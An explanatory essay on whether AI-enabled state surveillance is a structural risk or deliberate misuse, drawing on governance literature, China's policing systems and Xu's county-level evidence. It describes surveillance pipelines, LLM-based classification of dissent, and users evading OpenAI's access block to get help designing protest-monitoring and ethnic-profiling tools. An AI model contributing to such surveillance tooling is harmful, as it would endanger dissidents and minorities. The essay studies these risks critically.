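# AI surveillance and authoritarian rule: structural risk or deliberate misuse?

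## What do "structural risk" and "misuse" mean when the technology is surveillance?

Surveillance AI is software that identifies, tracks or assesses people from images, records or messages. The term covers facial recognition, which researchers have studied most, as well as licence-plate readers, programs that scan online posts, and police databases that combine records to pick out people for investigation. Governments of very different kinds use it. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces six systems from the first idea through purchase and testing to daily use, one each in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia.

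In 2018 and 2019, researchers who study the governance of AI warned that AI surveillance software would make it cheap to watch a whole population closely, and that this would shift power towards authoritarian governments. The danger is a structural risk if AI changes what surveillance costs and yields, so that governments slide into repression they would once have found too expensive, whoever is in charge. It is misuse if particular governments choose to persecute people and use AI to do it. The difference matters for remedies. A ban on sales to one abusive police force makes sense against misuse, but it achieves little if every other force faces the same temptation and can buy from someone else.

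### Accident, misuse and structure

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) sets out most of this vocabulary. Allan Dafoe then directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, and Remco Zwetsloot was a doctoral student in political science at Yale. They started from the already common division between accidents and misuse. An accident is harm from an AI system that behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Misuse is harm from people who use AI unethically, most clearly when harm is their aim.

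Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that the ideas of accident and misuse both focus attention on the last step before the harm, when a system fails or a person abuses a working one. Policy then focuses on that step too, they argued, through ethics guidelines, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. They wanted analysts to look further back, at how a technology changes the environment and incentives in which people make decisions. Structural risk is the risk that arises from these changes, which can lead to harm without malice or malfunction.

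They compare structural risk to an avalanche. Some event sets the snow moving, but it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep. The comparison rests on a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Someone who calls a harm misuse supposes that it would have been much less likely if one malicious person had had other motives or no access to the technology. Someone who calls it an accident supposes that it would have been much less likely if an engineer had been more careful. The structural perspective assumes that, in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk roughly the same.

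That counterfactual gives a replacement test, which asks whether the harm would be much the same if a different decision maker had been in charge or the same one had behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe start by assuming that the answer is "yes" in many situations, but each case needs its own evidence. Nobody can run the test directly on a government, so the nearest substitute is to compare cities that faced the same prices and orders under different officials, for instance, or one city before and after an official left.

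*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) later developed a closely related idea through stories of human extinction that no single human or machine agent causes. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, explained in a comment that "agent-agnostic" means that roles, such as producer and consumer in a market, explain the outcome better than particular agents do. In surveillance, the roles would be police chief, interior minister and camera vendor, and the question is how much the outcome depends on who fills them.

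Zwetsloot and Dafoe also distinguished two directions of influence between AI and structure. In the first, AI can change political, social or economic conditions so that even well-meaning and competent decision makers come under pressure to make costly or risky choices. They mention the erosion of privacy as an example, since AI may make data easier to collect, distribute and sell. In the second, existing pressures can shape how people build and deploy AI. Uber's engineers, for example, were under pressure to impress a new chief executive when they disabled an emergency brake before a fatal crash in 2018. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, adds feedback loops, in which the two kinds of influence reinforce each other. For example, a police force with more cameras has more footage, and so more reason to buy software that searches it.

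In discussing how structure affects AI, Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that risks that look at first like straightforward accidents or misuse may have structural causes. This is their most relevant point for surveillance. Officers who use a database to harass a journalist are misusing it, but promotion rules, budgets or a lack of courts may have made the harassment easy.

### A perspective or a category?

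*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) argues that structural risk is primarily a perspective, a way to examine any risk by looking for the incentives behind it, rather than a category that includes some risks and excludes others. One event can therefore be both structural and misuse, so there is no sensible answer to what share of AI risk is structural. It is more useful to ask how important structural causes were for a given harm, or how much a change in incentives would reduce it compared with other measures. Clarke and Whittlestone accept that a writer may define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, provided the writer says so and accepts vague boundaries.

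In one of their examples, AI erodes privacy by raising the payoff from building surveillance systems. They note that this can happen without ill will or incompetence. But the example covers only the loss of privacy. Detaining someone based on the footage takes a further decision, and that decision is harder to explain without ill will.

Later writers use the terms differently. Kilian treats structural risk as a distinct class with its own subtypes, but grants that it is clearer as a perspective. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Dafoe co-wrote, name misuse and structural risk as two of four risk areas and stress that the areas overlap. They keep the replacement test, defining structural risks as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, which a change in one person's behaviour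 or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. Their definition of misuse is narrower than the one from 2019, because it requires a user to cause harm intentionally and against the developer's intent.

Under that condition, if a company builds software to pick out members of an ethnic minority and the police use it to do so, this is not misuse as Shah and colleagues define it, because the police are acting as the developer intended. It is still unethical use in the 2019 sense. Shah and colleagues list unprecedented surveillance and the lock-in of dictatorships under structural risks, which they describe as harms that no human or AI intends, but a dictator who installs cameras to stay in office does intend that lock-in. Their definitions suit a company worried about strangers abusing its product. They fit less well where the state is the customer and the product does what the state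 ordered, so the 2019 sense of misuse is more useful here.

"Systemic risk" is related to "structural risk" and can be confused with it. The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses the term alongside malicious use and malfunction, and Inside Privacy's article *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* explains it as broader societal harm from widespread deployment. That definition is based on how far a harm spreads and leaves open whether one decision maker could have prevented it.

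The choice of label also affects who gets blamed. In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) objected that "accident" excuses developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain who wanted the disaster, which in his case was human extinction, and almost nobody wants that. He thought most such risk was structural, like climate change. A reader replied that "structural" sounded as though no specific person or organisation had been in the wrong. That reply has more force for surveillance than for extinction, because some governments do want to silence their critics.

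Clarke came to doubt that the categories were worth the trouble. In a later comment, he wrote that when something goes wrong, the cause can be ill intent, incompetence or incentives, and is often a complicated mixture. Another comment in the same discussion listed the grades of fault that lawyers use: intent, oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness, negligence and accident. These grades are useful for describing the fault of people involved with a surveillance system. A vendor who knows that a customer will turn the cameras on dissidents, but cares only about the sale, did not set out to harm anyone, yet blaming "incentives" alone would understate the vendor's fault.

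### A police chief buys cameras

An invented case helps show the difference between structural risk and misuse. The police chief of a provincial city buys 2,000 cameras with facial recognition. Burglaries have risen, the interior ministry ranks cities by the share of crimes they solve, the neighbouring city bought the same system last year, and the cameras cost less than extra patrols. Eighteen months later, a crowd protests against a sale of farmland. Officers search the footage, identify forty people in the crowd, and detain six of them on the eve of the next march. These detentions are preventive repression, which means acting against people before they protest or organise, based on a judgement of what they may do.

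If the case is treated as misuse, the problem is that someone unethically ordered the six arrests, and the remedies are to prosecute that person, take away access to the system or stop the vendor from selling to this force. A structural explanation starts with the ranking, the price and the neighbouring city. Its remedies are changing the ranking, requiring a court to approve searches of footage, or adopting a rule that binds every city at once.

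The replacement test gives different answers for different decisions within the same story. Another chief facing the same ranking and price would probably have bought the cameras. The arrests are harder to judge. If the ministry punishes any chief who lets a march go ahead, replacing this one would change little. But if chiefs elsewhere own the same cameras and leave marchers alone, the arrests depended on this chief.

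Whether a harm counts as structural also depends on which official one imagines replacing. A new police chief would still be under the ministry's order, but a new minister or head of government might withdraw it. A harm can therefore survive the replacement of every police chief in a country and still depend on one person at the top. Dictatorships concentrate decisions in this way, so anyone who calls a harm there "structural" has to specify the level at which replacing officials would make no difference.

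### Checking one face and searching a crowd

The term "facial recognition" covers two different operations, which Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act distinguishes. Biometric verification is a one-to-one check that compares a face with data the same person provided earlier, to confirm or reject a claimed identity. Biometric identification compares a face with the faces of many people in a database to find out who someone is.

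Identification becomes a tool of mass surveillance when the people in front of the camera don't have to do anything. Recital 17 of the same law uses the term "remote biometric identification" for identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance and often many at once. The European Commission gives examples that fall outside the term, such as unlocking a smartphone or entering a stadium through a gate where each visitor has to step in front of a camera that checks for banned fans.

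The system has to scan everybody in a crowd to find one wanted person, as campaigners for a ban point out in Biometric Update's *Defining remote biometric identification technically and legally*. A phone lock makes one comparison to verify its user, while a street system that checks 50,000 passers-by against a watchlist of 1,000 faces makes 50 million, any of which could be wrong. Good performance at verification is therefore weak evidence of how a program will perform in a public square.

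### Autocracies, democracies and entrenchment

Sania and colleagues distinguish authoritarianism as a type of regime, with limited pluralism, limited competition or leaders who answer to nobody, from authoritarian practices, which can occur under any regime. They expected the features of AI systems that enable such practices to differ strongly between regimes. But they found them in both autocracies and democracies, in varying combinations: police access to administrative data, human checks that users ignore, and gaps in regulation. The study covers six systems, chosen partly because enough documentation existed in English, so it can show that such features occur in democracies but not how common they are.

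Statistical studies need a cruder measure, and many use a numerical index such as the Polity score, which runs from −10 (most autocratic) to +10 (most democratic). They then divide the scale into autocracies, weak democracies and mature democracies. A weak democracy typically holds real elections but has weak courts, parliaments or media. Researchers choose the cut-offs, so the same country can count as a weak democracy in one study and an autocracy in another, even if its rulers govern the same way.

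Authoritarian entrenchment is a rise in the chance that an undemocratic government, or one becoming undemocratic, stays in power, compared with what would have happened otherwise. A ruler who buys cameras and lasts another twenty years may have been secure without them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and that an account of how it could become permanent has to explain why the available means of correction fail. For a government, those means include elections, courts, a free press, protest and rivals within the ruling group.

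### Adoption, less unrest and longer rule

It takes separate evidence to show that a government bought a surveillance system, that the system works, and that it keeps the government in power. Writers on this subject often infer the second from the first and the third from the second.

Adoption means that a government acquired a system. Contracts, tenders and visible cameras can prove this and show what officials were willing to pay for, but they don't prove that anyone connected the cameras, trained the operators or acted on the alerts.

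Less unrest means fewer or smaller protests than there would have been without the system. Comparing places that have many cameras with places that have few can mislead in either direction. Officials may buy the most cameras where protest is already frequent, which makes surveillance look useless or even as if it provokes protest. Or they may buy the most where money is plentiful and people are content, which makes it look effective. The harm to individuals does not depend on whether unrest falls. The six people in the invented city lose their liberty even if their march would have troubled no one.

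Longer rule means that the government survives when it would otherwise have fallen. Protests can bring down a government, but so can coups, splits in a ruling party and lost elections, and a system that clears the streets may do nothing to prevent those. Conversely, a ruler who uses the same software to watch generals and ministers might stay in office longer without preventing any demonstrations.

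## What did the early warnings predict, and did they call the danger structural?

Six texts published between February 2018 and February 2019 set out the early case that AI would favour authoritarian rule. The last, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article, introduced the term "structural risk" but does not mention authoritarian governments. The texts that do discuss such governments mostly describe rulers who choose repression and use AI to carry it out. None of these authors argued in full that AI surveillance is a structural risk, so readers have to piece that claim together from several texts.

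### Robust totalitarianism

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lists four ways advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. The first is "robust totalitarianism". The others are war between great powers, superhuman AI systems that do not share human values, and a gradual loss of values as everyone adapts to competition. Dafoe thought that lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons, sensors and people's digital traces could together shift power from the public to elites, especially leaders. He also worried that these tools could make it easier for a leader to capture a democratic state and consolidate control over it.

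He did not say this was likely. The preface to the agenda explains that a focus on extreme risks does not imply that they are probable. In his slides for a talk to AI researchers, *Governing the AI Revolution*, Dafoe listed the assumption that it does as a common misunderstanding. The slides also place "surveillance and control" among the extreme challenges from near-term AI, so he thought this danger could arise before machines reached human-level intelligence.

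Dafoe reasoned that people would soon reveal much about their behaviour, intentions and friendships just by using digital systems, through search queries, emails, phone locations and faces on camera. A "first order effect" would be to shift power towards whoever could use this information, which would plausibly reinforce government authority, "and thus authoritarian systems". That last step needs more argument, because a democratic government that learns more about its citizens also gains authority over them but can still lose the next election. Dafoe also wrote that the technology may help a state "that is willing to do so" to disrupt groups that work against it, so the danger he described still depends partly on the ruler's intentions. Autonomous weapons would add to the danger by letting a dictator use force without the consent of military officers, whose refusal has sometimes restrained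 leaders.

The agenda also lists possible benefits. Personal AI advisers could make it easier for citizens to follow politics. Software could search social media for people who share a neglected opinion and help them form a coalition, or let a voter promise to support a third party only if 40% of the other voters do the same. Surveillance could help countries check that others are keeping to an agreement on AI. It might also protect privacy, since some forms of encryption let a computer search records for evidence of crime without showing anyone the records.

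Dafoe expected the personal advisers to come late, perhaps close to when AI reaches general human-level ability. If he was right about the order, governments would have the monitoring tools first. The encrypted form of surveillance also depends on a government choosing to limit what it can see, and an autocrat has little reason to do that.

Dafoe called all four risks "negative externalities", meaning harms to people other than those responsible for the developments. Factory smoke is the textbook example. The idea is close to structural risk, and it fits a programmer who improves facial recognition for phones and thereby helps a police force abroad. It is a worse fit for the ruler who orders the surveillance, because controlling dissidents is the ruler's purpose, not a by-product like smoke. Dafoe proposed building the right institutions, which he thought could radically reduce these risks.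 In a dictatorship, however, those institutions would need the consent of the ruler whose power they would limit.

### Privacy erosion without surveillance states

Six months later, Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated structural risk mainly with war. Before 1914, Europe's interlocking railway timetables pushed governments to mobilise quickly and completely. In the future, AI might help states find each other's hidden nuclear forces and so tempt them to strike early. In both cases, rivals reacting to each other can cause a disaster that none of them wanted. A government that watches its own citizens is in a different position, since it has most of the power and may get the result it wanted.

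They mention privacy only briefly, as an example alongside monopolies and lost jobs. The example treats data partly as a source of profit, which suggests companies more than secret police, and they add that privacy erosion could also be malicious. Their article therefore leaves open whether state surveillance is a structural risk.

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone came closer with their example of surveillance systems that erode privacy without ill intent. They list this among five harms that AI indirectly helps to cause, and say that two of the others, mass misinformation and the spread of dangerous science to bad actors, do involve some ill intent.

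That division is hard to defend when a repressive state buys the surveillance technology. In the misinformation example, AI makes a harmful activity cheaper, so bad actors do more of it. That description would also fit a secret police force that buys cameras. The surveillance example is a better fit for a city that installs cameras to deter burglary and ends up with a record of where everybody goes.

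### Surveillance as deliberate use

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) discussed surveillance states in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* a year before the term "structural risk" appeared. Dafoe was one of the 26 authors. They considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, and only cases in which someone deliberately uses AI to undermine another's security. They set aside threats that arise between actors without malicious aims, although they called them "real, important, and urgent". Their report treats surveillance as malicious use because of this scope, so the classification is not evidence that they thought structural causes unimportant.

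One fictional scenario from the early warnings is about a man called Avinash, who is angry about corruption and cyberattacks. He posts long rants online, calls for protests, and orders materials for a protest sign and some smoke bombs. The next day a police officer comes to his workplace because a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him as a potential threat.

Brundage and colleagues based the scenario on cost. They thought that states could already gather data on most of their citizens, but that many authoritarian regimes could not afford to use it efficiently. AI would help them decide whom to watch, for instance by analysing social networks to find the likely leaders of an opposition group. It would also make each person cheaper to watch, since software could pick out the few video clips an officer should see. Once a company has trained a facial recognition system, a police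 force can run it on many more cameras for much less than it would cost to hire analysts.

Although the report is about malice, its general discussion of threats includes an argument about incentives. Such a fall in cost lets more actors carry out attacks, lets those who already could do so more often, and makes some new targets worthwhile. Applied to surveillance, this means the police may now open a file on a minor critic they once ignored.

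Brundage and colleagues also suggested that the role of deliberate planning differs by regime. In liberal democracies, they wrote, the use of communication technology to change politics is more of "an emergent phenomenon", arising from a web of companies, government and others. In states like China, they saw "an explicit and deliberate effort" to shape political discussion. They were writing more about censorship and online debate than about cameras, so the contrast may not fully apply to camera surveillance. They were also cautious about predicting who would gain, because social media had helped both protesters in Egypt and Ukraine and the intelligence services that monitored public attitudes.

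*The Road to Digital Unfreedom* (Feldstein, 2019) gave the fullest early account of why an autocrat would want this technology. Steven Feldstein, then at Boise State University, had been a human rights official at the US State Department. In his opening examples, all from 2018, a Malaysian security force arranged to put facial recognition from the Chinese company Yitu on its officers' body cameras, and Singapore planned to test cameras on lampposts. Zimbabwe reportedly signed a deal with another Chinese company, CloudWalk, for facial recognition and a national image database. These plans and contracts are evidence only of adoption.

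Feldstein argued that rulers who repress through soldiers and police have to pay for a large force that might turn on them. AI would ease both problems because surveillance would need fewer people. Citizens who believed that software was reading all their messages would also conform out of fear, with little need for violence.

Feldstein supported the argument with figures on how autocrats lose office. Coups accounted for 48.6% of exits between 1946 and 1988 but only 13% between 1989 and 2017, when popular revolts and lost elections were the most common causes. He concluded that dictators who want to stay in power should spend their money on controlling protest and rigging elections, and that AI would help with both. The figures support the view that crowds and voters had become the larger threat, but they cannot show that AI removes that threat, since most of the period came before governments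 had these systems.

The article describes three scenarios. In the first, a one-party government short of money uses AI to select opposition leaders for detention and to spot crowds before they grow. In the second, which is modelled closely on Xinjiang in western China, a government tries to hold down a restive province. In the third, a ruler spreads disinformation to win an election. Xinjiang fits poorly with the claim that AI repression needs few people, because Feldstein himself described police stations every few hundred feet there and tens of thousands of security agents. He answered that a comparable system without AI would have cost much more, but he gave no estimate.

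Feldstein accused one government, China, of spreading the technology as part of its foreign policy. But he also wrote that any illiberal government facing popular challenges has a natural interest in such tools, and that states would copy each other once the tools had proved their value. He did not call this argument structural, but it is, since it would hold for almost any ruler in the same position.

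### Arguments from the technology itself

The historian Yuval Noah Harari gave the technology a larger role. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), published in The Atlantic, he argued that AI could erase many of democracy's practical advantages and concentrate power in a small elite. He expected information technology and biotechnology together to reveal people's emotions and choices, which might make liberal democracy and free markets obsolete. On this view, it hardly matters who the ruler is. Harari did leave room for choice, since he thought power would become concentrated if nobody acted to stop it. His claim is too broad to test because he gave no date and did not say how anyone would recognise obsolescence.

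Nicholas Wright made a more specific argument in *AI, China, Russia, and the Global Order* (Ahmed, Bajema and colleagues, 2018), a white paper for the US military's Joint Staff. He edited the paper and wrote its first four chapters. Wright noted that AI had advanced most in perception since about 2012, in tasks such as recognising faces, understanding speech and finding patterns in large datasets. Surveillance and censorship need these abilities, so he concluded that the new technology suited authoritarian government best. He thought it might let a large industrial country make its citizens rich and still control them, which no such country had managed for long without becoming a liberal democracy.

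Of these early writers, Wright came closest to the replacement test. He wrote that it "may not matter" whether China's government was following a plan or building a digital authoritarian state inadvertently, because its growing dependence on AI and data would produce such a state either way. His argument doesn't require a master plan, but it still involves some intention, because officials had to order each system. Wright also quotes China's 2017 AI development plan, which promised that AI would help maintain "social stability".

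His expectations for democracies also weaken the argument from technology. He thought that mass surveillance depended on merging tax, medical and police records with data from people's phones, and he was cautiously optimistic that established democracies would stop their governments from doing this. If the same technology leads to different results under different laws, the laws explain much of the outcome.

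Other contributors to the white paper doubted how far the Chinese model would go. Shazeda Ahmed had studied Chinese cities trying to pool data on the trustworthiness of residents and businesses, and found huge technical and administrative obstacles. Jaclyn Kerr described how Russia controlled information through less visible and often non-technical means, which she thought many countries would find easier to copy. Kerr's point makes it harder to test later whether AI keeps governments in power, because the older methods might have been enough without AI.

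More recently, Sania and colleagues made a narrower claim than Harari did. They still hold that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labour of surveillance at scale, but they write that AI systems do not originate authoritarian practices but extend their reach and make it harder to hold anyone accountable.

### Five predictions

The early warnings included few dates and no thresholds, so their claims must be made more precise before evidence can count against them. All five predictions below could come true whether the danger is structural or deliberate, so they are not a substitute for the replacement test.

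1. Monitoring becomes cheaper. A government should be able to watch the same number of people with less money and fewer officers. Brundage and colleagues, Feldstein and Wright all rely on this. A rising security budget would not refute it, because a government may spend the savings on watching more people, but a rising cost per person watched would.

2. Autocracies adopt surveillance AI more than other governments do. Feldstein expected them to buy it and copy each other, and he later compiled an index of adoption across countries. A fair comparison has to allow for wealth, since rich democracies can also afford cameras.

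3. Unrest falls. Places with these systems should have fewer or smaller protests than they would have had without them. This follows from Feldstein's scenario of early detentions and crowd monitoring.

4. Autocrats rule for longer. Dafoe's word "robust" implies this, and so does Wright's remark that a system of control would insure China's government against a stalled economy. The prediction fails if autocrats with surveillance AI lose power as often as similar autocrats without it.

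5. Democracies erode. Dafoe thought that AI could make democracies in general more vulnerable to a totalitarian turn. Feldstein expected the worst damage in fragile or backsliding democracies, among which he counted Poland, Hungary and the Philippines, and less in advanced ones with strong checks on government. Equal damage in both groups would count against Feldstein and Wright, and would support Harari's view that the technology itself favours tyranny.

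## How could AI surveillance strengthen an autocrat, and what limits it?

A government that wants to control people by watching them has to collect data, identify the people in it, judge which of them are threats, and act on that judgement. The early warnings relied on monitoring being cheap, but AI has cut the cost of some of these steps far more than others. Judging who is a threat is the hardest step, and the main objection to the early warnings concerns it.

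### From the camera to the arrest

A government can collect a great deal of data and act on it without AI. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) describes one such system, the Golden Shield Project, a police data system that China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. Its first phase, which ended in 2005, linked local population databases across the country and put identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés, stations and ticket offices. If a blacklisted petitioner (someone who travels to complain to higher authorities) booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip.

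AI matters more once surveillance produces more material than any police force could hire people to review. By 2019, for example, Shanghai's "Public Security Brain" drew on more than 700,000 detectors and sensors, according to *The party's AI*, a report by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute.

China's police also kept their records in many separate bureaus. NetAskari recounts in *Smart policing with Chinese characters* that, from 2017, a campaign for "smart policing" pushed these bureaus to digitise and combine their data. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, Rinaldi and Mei (2026) regard AI as a workaround for a fragmented bureaucracy. Xi Jinping has centralised authority over internal security without unifying the agencies that do the work, and AI platforms are meant to give the central leadership a better view of those agencies.

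AI works best at the identification step. In 2020, the security ministry's newspaper reported that Hangzhou's police system had matched a man on the street to a known fugitive, and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. The police already had his picture and a reason to arrest him, so the software only had to find him.

Judging risk is harder because it means predicting what someone will do. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent for software that warns police when an incident starts to develop and reviews footage of any incident it missed in order to improve. Over the previous year, Chinese institutions had proposed many similar systems that would combine street cameras, noise sensors, social media posts and reports from social services. Patents and proposals are weaker evidence than purchases, and they provide little evidence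 about whether the predictions are accurate. Ji's *AI-empowered safety* (2026), in the state magazine Beijing Review, calls AI a main driver of China's growing safety and cites a 12.8% fall in criminal cases in 2025. But a one-year fall in a national total is not enough to separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes.

The resources a government needs to act against someone depend on the action. Detaining a person takes officers, a vehicle and a cell, but if everyone needs a digital permit to travel, the government can block a journey with a single database entry.

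### What language models add

Older censorship software looked for banned words, and people had to read whatever needed interpretation. China's "public opinion monitoring" industry employs tens of thousands of people, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025). Language models can take over much of this reading. A leaked dataset of about 300 gigabytes contains 133,000 pieces of content and instructions for a model to classify and rank sensitive material. According to TechNadu's *Advanced Chinese AI Censorship System Exposed by Dataset Leaked Online*, such a model can recognise historical analogies and idioms that a keyword filter would miss. The sensitive topics include labour disputes, rural poverty and environmental scandals. People complain about these things long before they plan protests, so a government that can read every complaint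 may get an early warning.

Language models can also turn police reports, complaints and transcripts, which have no fixed format, into records that other software can search. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that it had added DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, to its city management system. Many local police bureaus made similar announcements that year. Police in Weiyuan County, Gansu province, wrote that their system could analyse suspects' movements and the features of their vehicles. These forces were advertising their own systems, and Ryan and colleagues judge that generative AI is still at a fairly early stage in city surveillance. They think its main value is probably in handling large amounts of data and helping officials act quickly, whether after a traffic accident or before a small protest grows.

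Companies have little commercial reason to build good models for minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan, and Ryan and colleagues found that DeepSeek and most other commercial models cannot monitor these languages effectively. The Chinese state is therefore paying for models explicitly intended to monitor text, video and audio in them. If these models work, the police will need fewer people who speak the languages and might sympathise with those being monitored.

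Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for online censors in China and concluded that companies still need people to make cultural and political judgements, though they expect this need to shrink.

Other evidence comes from people who asked ChatGPT for help with surveillance. OpenAI blocks access from China, but some users get around this, and the company has published reports on those it caught. *Operation "Peer Review"* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a group of accounts, probably from China, whose users were writing sales pitches for a tool that would read posts on X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms. According to the pitches, the tool looked for calls to join demonstrations about human rights in China and passed its findings to Chinese authorities. One user was also fixing code that seemed to run the tool, which relied mostly on a small version of Llama, a model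 that Meta lets anyone download. People banned from ChatGPT can still run Llama on their own computers.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes another user, probably linked to a Chinese government body, who wanted a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The tool would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by people the police considered high-risk. The Golden Shield did something similar with petitioners twenty years ago, and ChatGPT only helped write the proposal. In a case from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), a user asked for the concept of a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", analyse their videos and send risk notifications. ChatGPT replied with about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting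 it.

These requests are good evidence of what some officials or contractors wanted but poor evidence of what the police have, since OpenAI could not confirm that any government agency had used the tools. OpenAI also has an interest in the subject, because it promotes its products as "democratic AI". But another developer, Anthropic, also disclosed in September 2026 that it had disrupted a suspected intelligence operation, aligned with China's government, that misused its Claude models, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026).

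### Acting early with fewer people

The risk Feldstein described, of a large force turning on its ruler, is smaller if the police can act early. When they learn of a march a week in advance, a few officers can visit the organisers at home, and nobody has to order hundreds of others to attack the crowd. Cheap monitoring therefore makes preventive repression possible where the police would once have noticed nothing until the crowd formed.

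Xu suggests two ways digital surveillance could make a dictator safer. Governments that act early depend less on soldiers and paramilitaries, which lowers the risk of a military coup. Digital systems can also replace some of the informers and agents that a state such as East Germany relied on, who may themselves threaten the ruler. Xu leaves both ideas for others to study, and his data do not test either.

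Software can also make it harder for officials to be lenient. Shanghai's prosecutors use an AI system that recommends whether to prosecute and what sentence to seek. They can still drop a case when the system recommends prosecution, but they have to explain why and send an approval form to a superior, according to an account that Ryan and colleagues quote.

Even so, machines have hardly replaced people in China's surveillance system. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Communist Party still relies on a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations. If surveillance fails to prevent unrest, the ruler needs armed men again, as Iran's government did in January 2026 despite its street cameras.

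### Arrests in place of welfare

Xu's theory explains why a ruler with better information might treat the whole population worse. Rulers can stay in power by repressing people or by buying their support (co-optation). Xu argues that stable dictatorships mostly combine repression of selected individuals with benefits for everyone, such as clinics and pensions. Mass violence damages the economy and provokes a backlash. Bribing determined opponents individually is expensive, and they may take the money and protest anyway.

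In Xu's theory, the ruler's opponents are either radicals, who are keen to protest, or moderates, whose support is cheaper to buy. A successful protest needs both. The ruler would like to lock up the radicals but cannot tell who they are, because people hide their opinions from a government that punishes dissent. Giving benefits to everyone keeps the moderates at home without the ruler having to identify them. Once surveillance makes the police likely enough to find the radicals, arresting them becomes cheaper than providing those benefits. Xu therefore predicts that better surveillance will lead to more targeted repression and less spending on the public.

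An example with invented numbers shows where the change would happen. Suppose a county has 500,000 residents, of whom 500 are radicals. Clinics that satisfy the moderates cost 10 million yuan, and each detention costs 10,000 yuan. If half the people the police detain are radicals, they can catch all 500 with 1,000 detentions, which cost the same as the clinics. If only one in ten is a radical, they have to detain 5,000 people, which costs 50 million yuan, five times as much as the clinics. The theory thus depends on how accurately the police can identify radicals.

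Xu tested his predictions on about 2,860 Chinese counties. The government introduced the Golden Shield in stages, so he could compare how spending changed in counties that had a finished system and in those that did not yet have one. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the system.

After 2005, counties with a finished system spent an estimated 11.6% more on public security than they would have without it. Two other statistical methods put the increase at 3.6% and 6.9%. These figures exclude most of the cost of the Golden Shield itself, which the central government paid. Welfare and agriculture spending grew more slowly in these counties, while education spending showed no clear difference. The shortfall in welfare and agriculture spending was about 60% larger than the extra security spending, so the counties did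 more than move money from one budget to the other.

Xu studied arrests using the second phase of the project, which brought street cameras to about 660 pilot counties and districts between 2008 and 2012. He counted 4,531 political detentions from 2006 to 2017 in a database kept by a US government commission. The cameras led to about 0.1 extra detentions per county each year, which Xu describes as almost a doubling because the average was only 0.13. The effect remained when he left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang. By 2017 the gap between pilot counties and the rest had closed. Perhaps the police had already arrested most dissidents, or perhaps people had learned to hide. Xu's data are not enough to tell which.

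The evidence is stronger for arrests than for public benefits. In the second phase, pilot counties fell behind by 2.4% in hospital beds and 4.7% in grain output, but showed no clear change in welfare centres or school pupils. Grain output is also a rough measure of government support for farmers, since it depends on the weather too. More importantly, Xu measured spending and arrests, not whether protests declined or the government became more secure. Most of the systems he studied were databases, keyword searches and ordinary cameras from before the recent advances in AI. If these basic tools increased repression, more advanced ones might increase it further, but only if they are better at finding radicals.

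### One million people and ten threats

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, doubt that they are. Software that predicts threats gives each person a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the police investigate. Raising the threshold means the police flag fewer innocent people (false positives) but miss more real threats (false negatives), and lowering it does the reverse. They call this choice "the autocrat's calibration dilemma".

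It is especially hard because real threats are rare. The share of a population that has the trait in question is called the base rate, and when it is very low, even a small error rate produces a flood of false alarms. In Anastasopoulos and Lian's example, software that is 99% accurate scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. Suppose this means that the software flags 99% of the threats (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity). The results are:

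- Threats flagged: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9
- Innocent people flagged: 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000

Only about one in a thousand people on the list is a threat, with roughly 10 threats among 10,000 innocent people. Acting on every flag therefore benefits the ruler only if the gain from stopping one threat is more than about 1,000 times the ruler's loss from harming one innocent person. That loss includes police time, lost work and public anger.

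Some rulers may accept false positives because they think one good organiser could bring down the government, or because they care very little about the people they harm, as in Xinjiang, where the authorities tolerated a great many false positives. A ruler can also reduce the harm from each mistake by sending an officer to ask questions before anyone is arrested. But 10,000 interviews take time, and Anastasopoulos and Lian note that such checks remove the speed advantage that made AI attractive.

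### Would better AI solve the problem?

Anastasopoulos and Lian say that "No amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events." But their arithmetic depends on the error rates, which a stricter threshold or better software can change.

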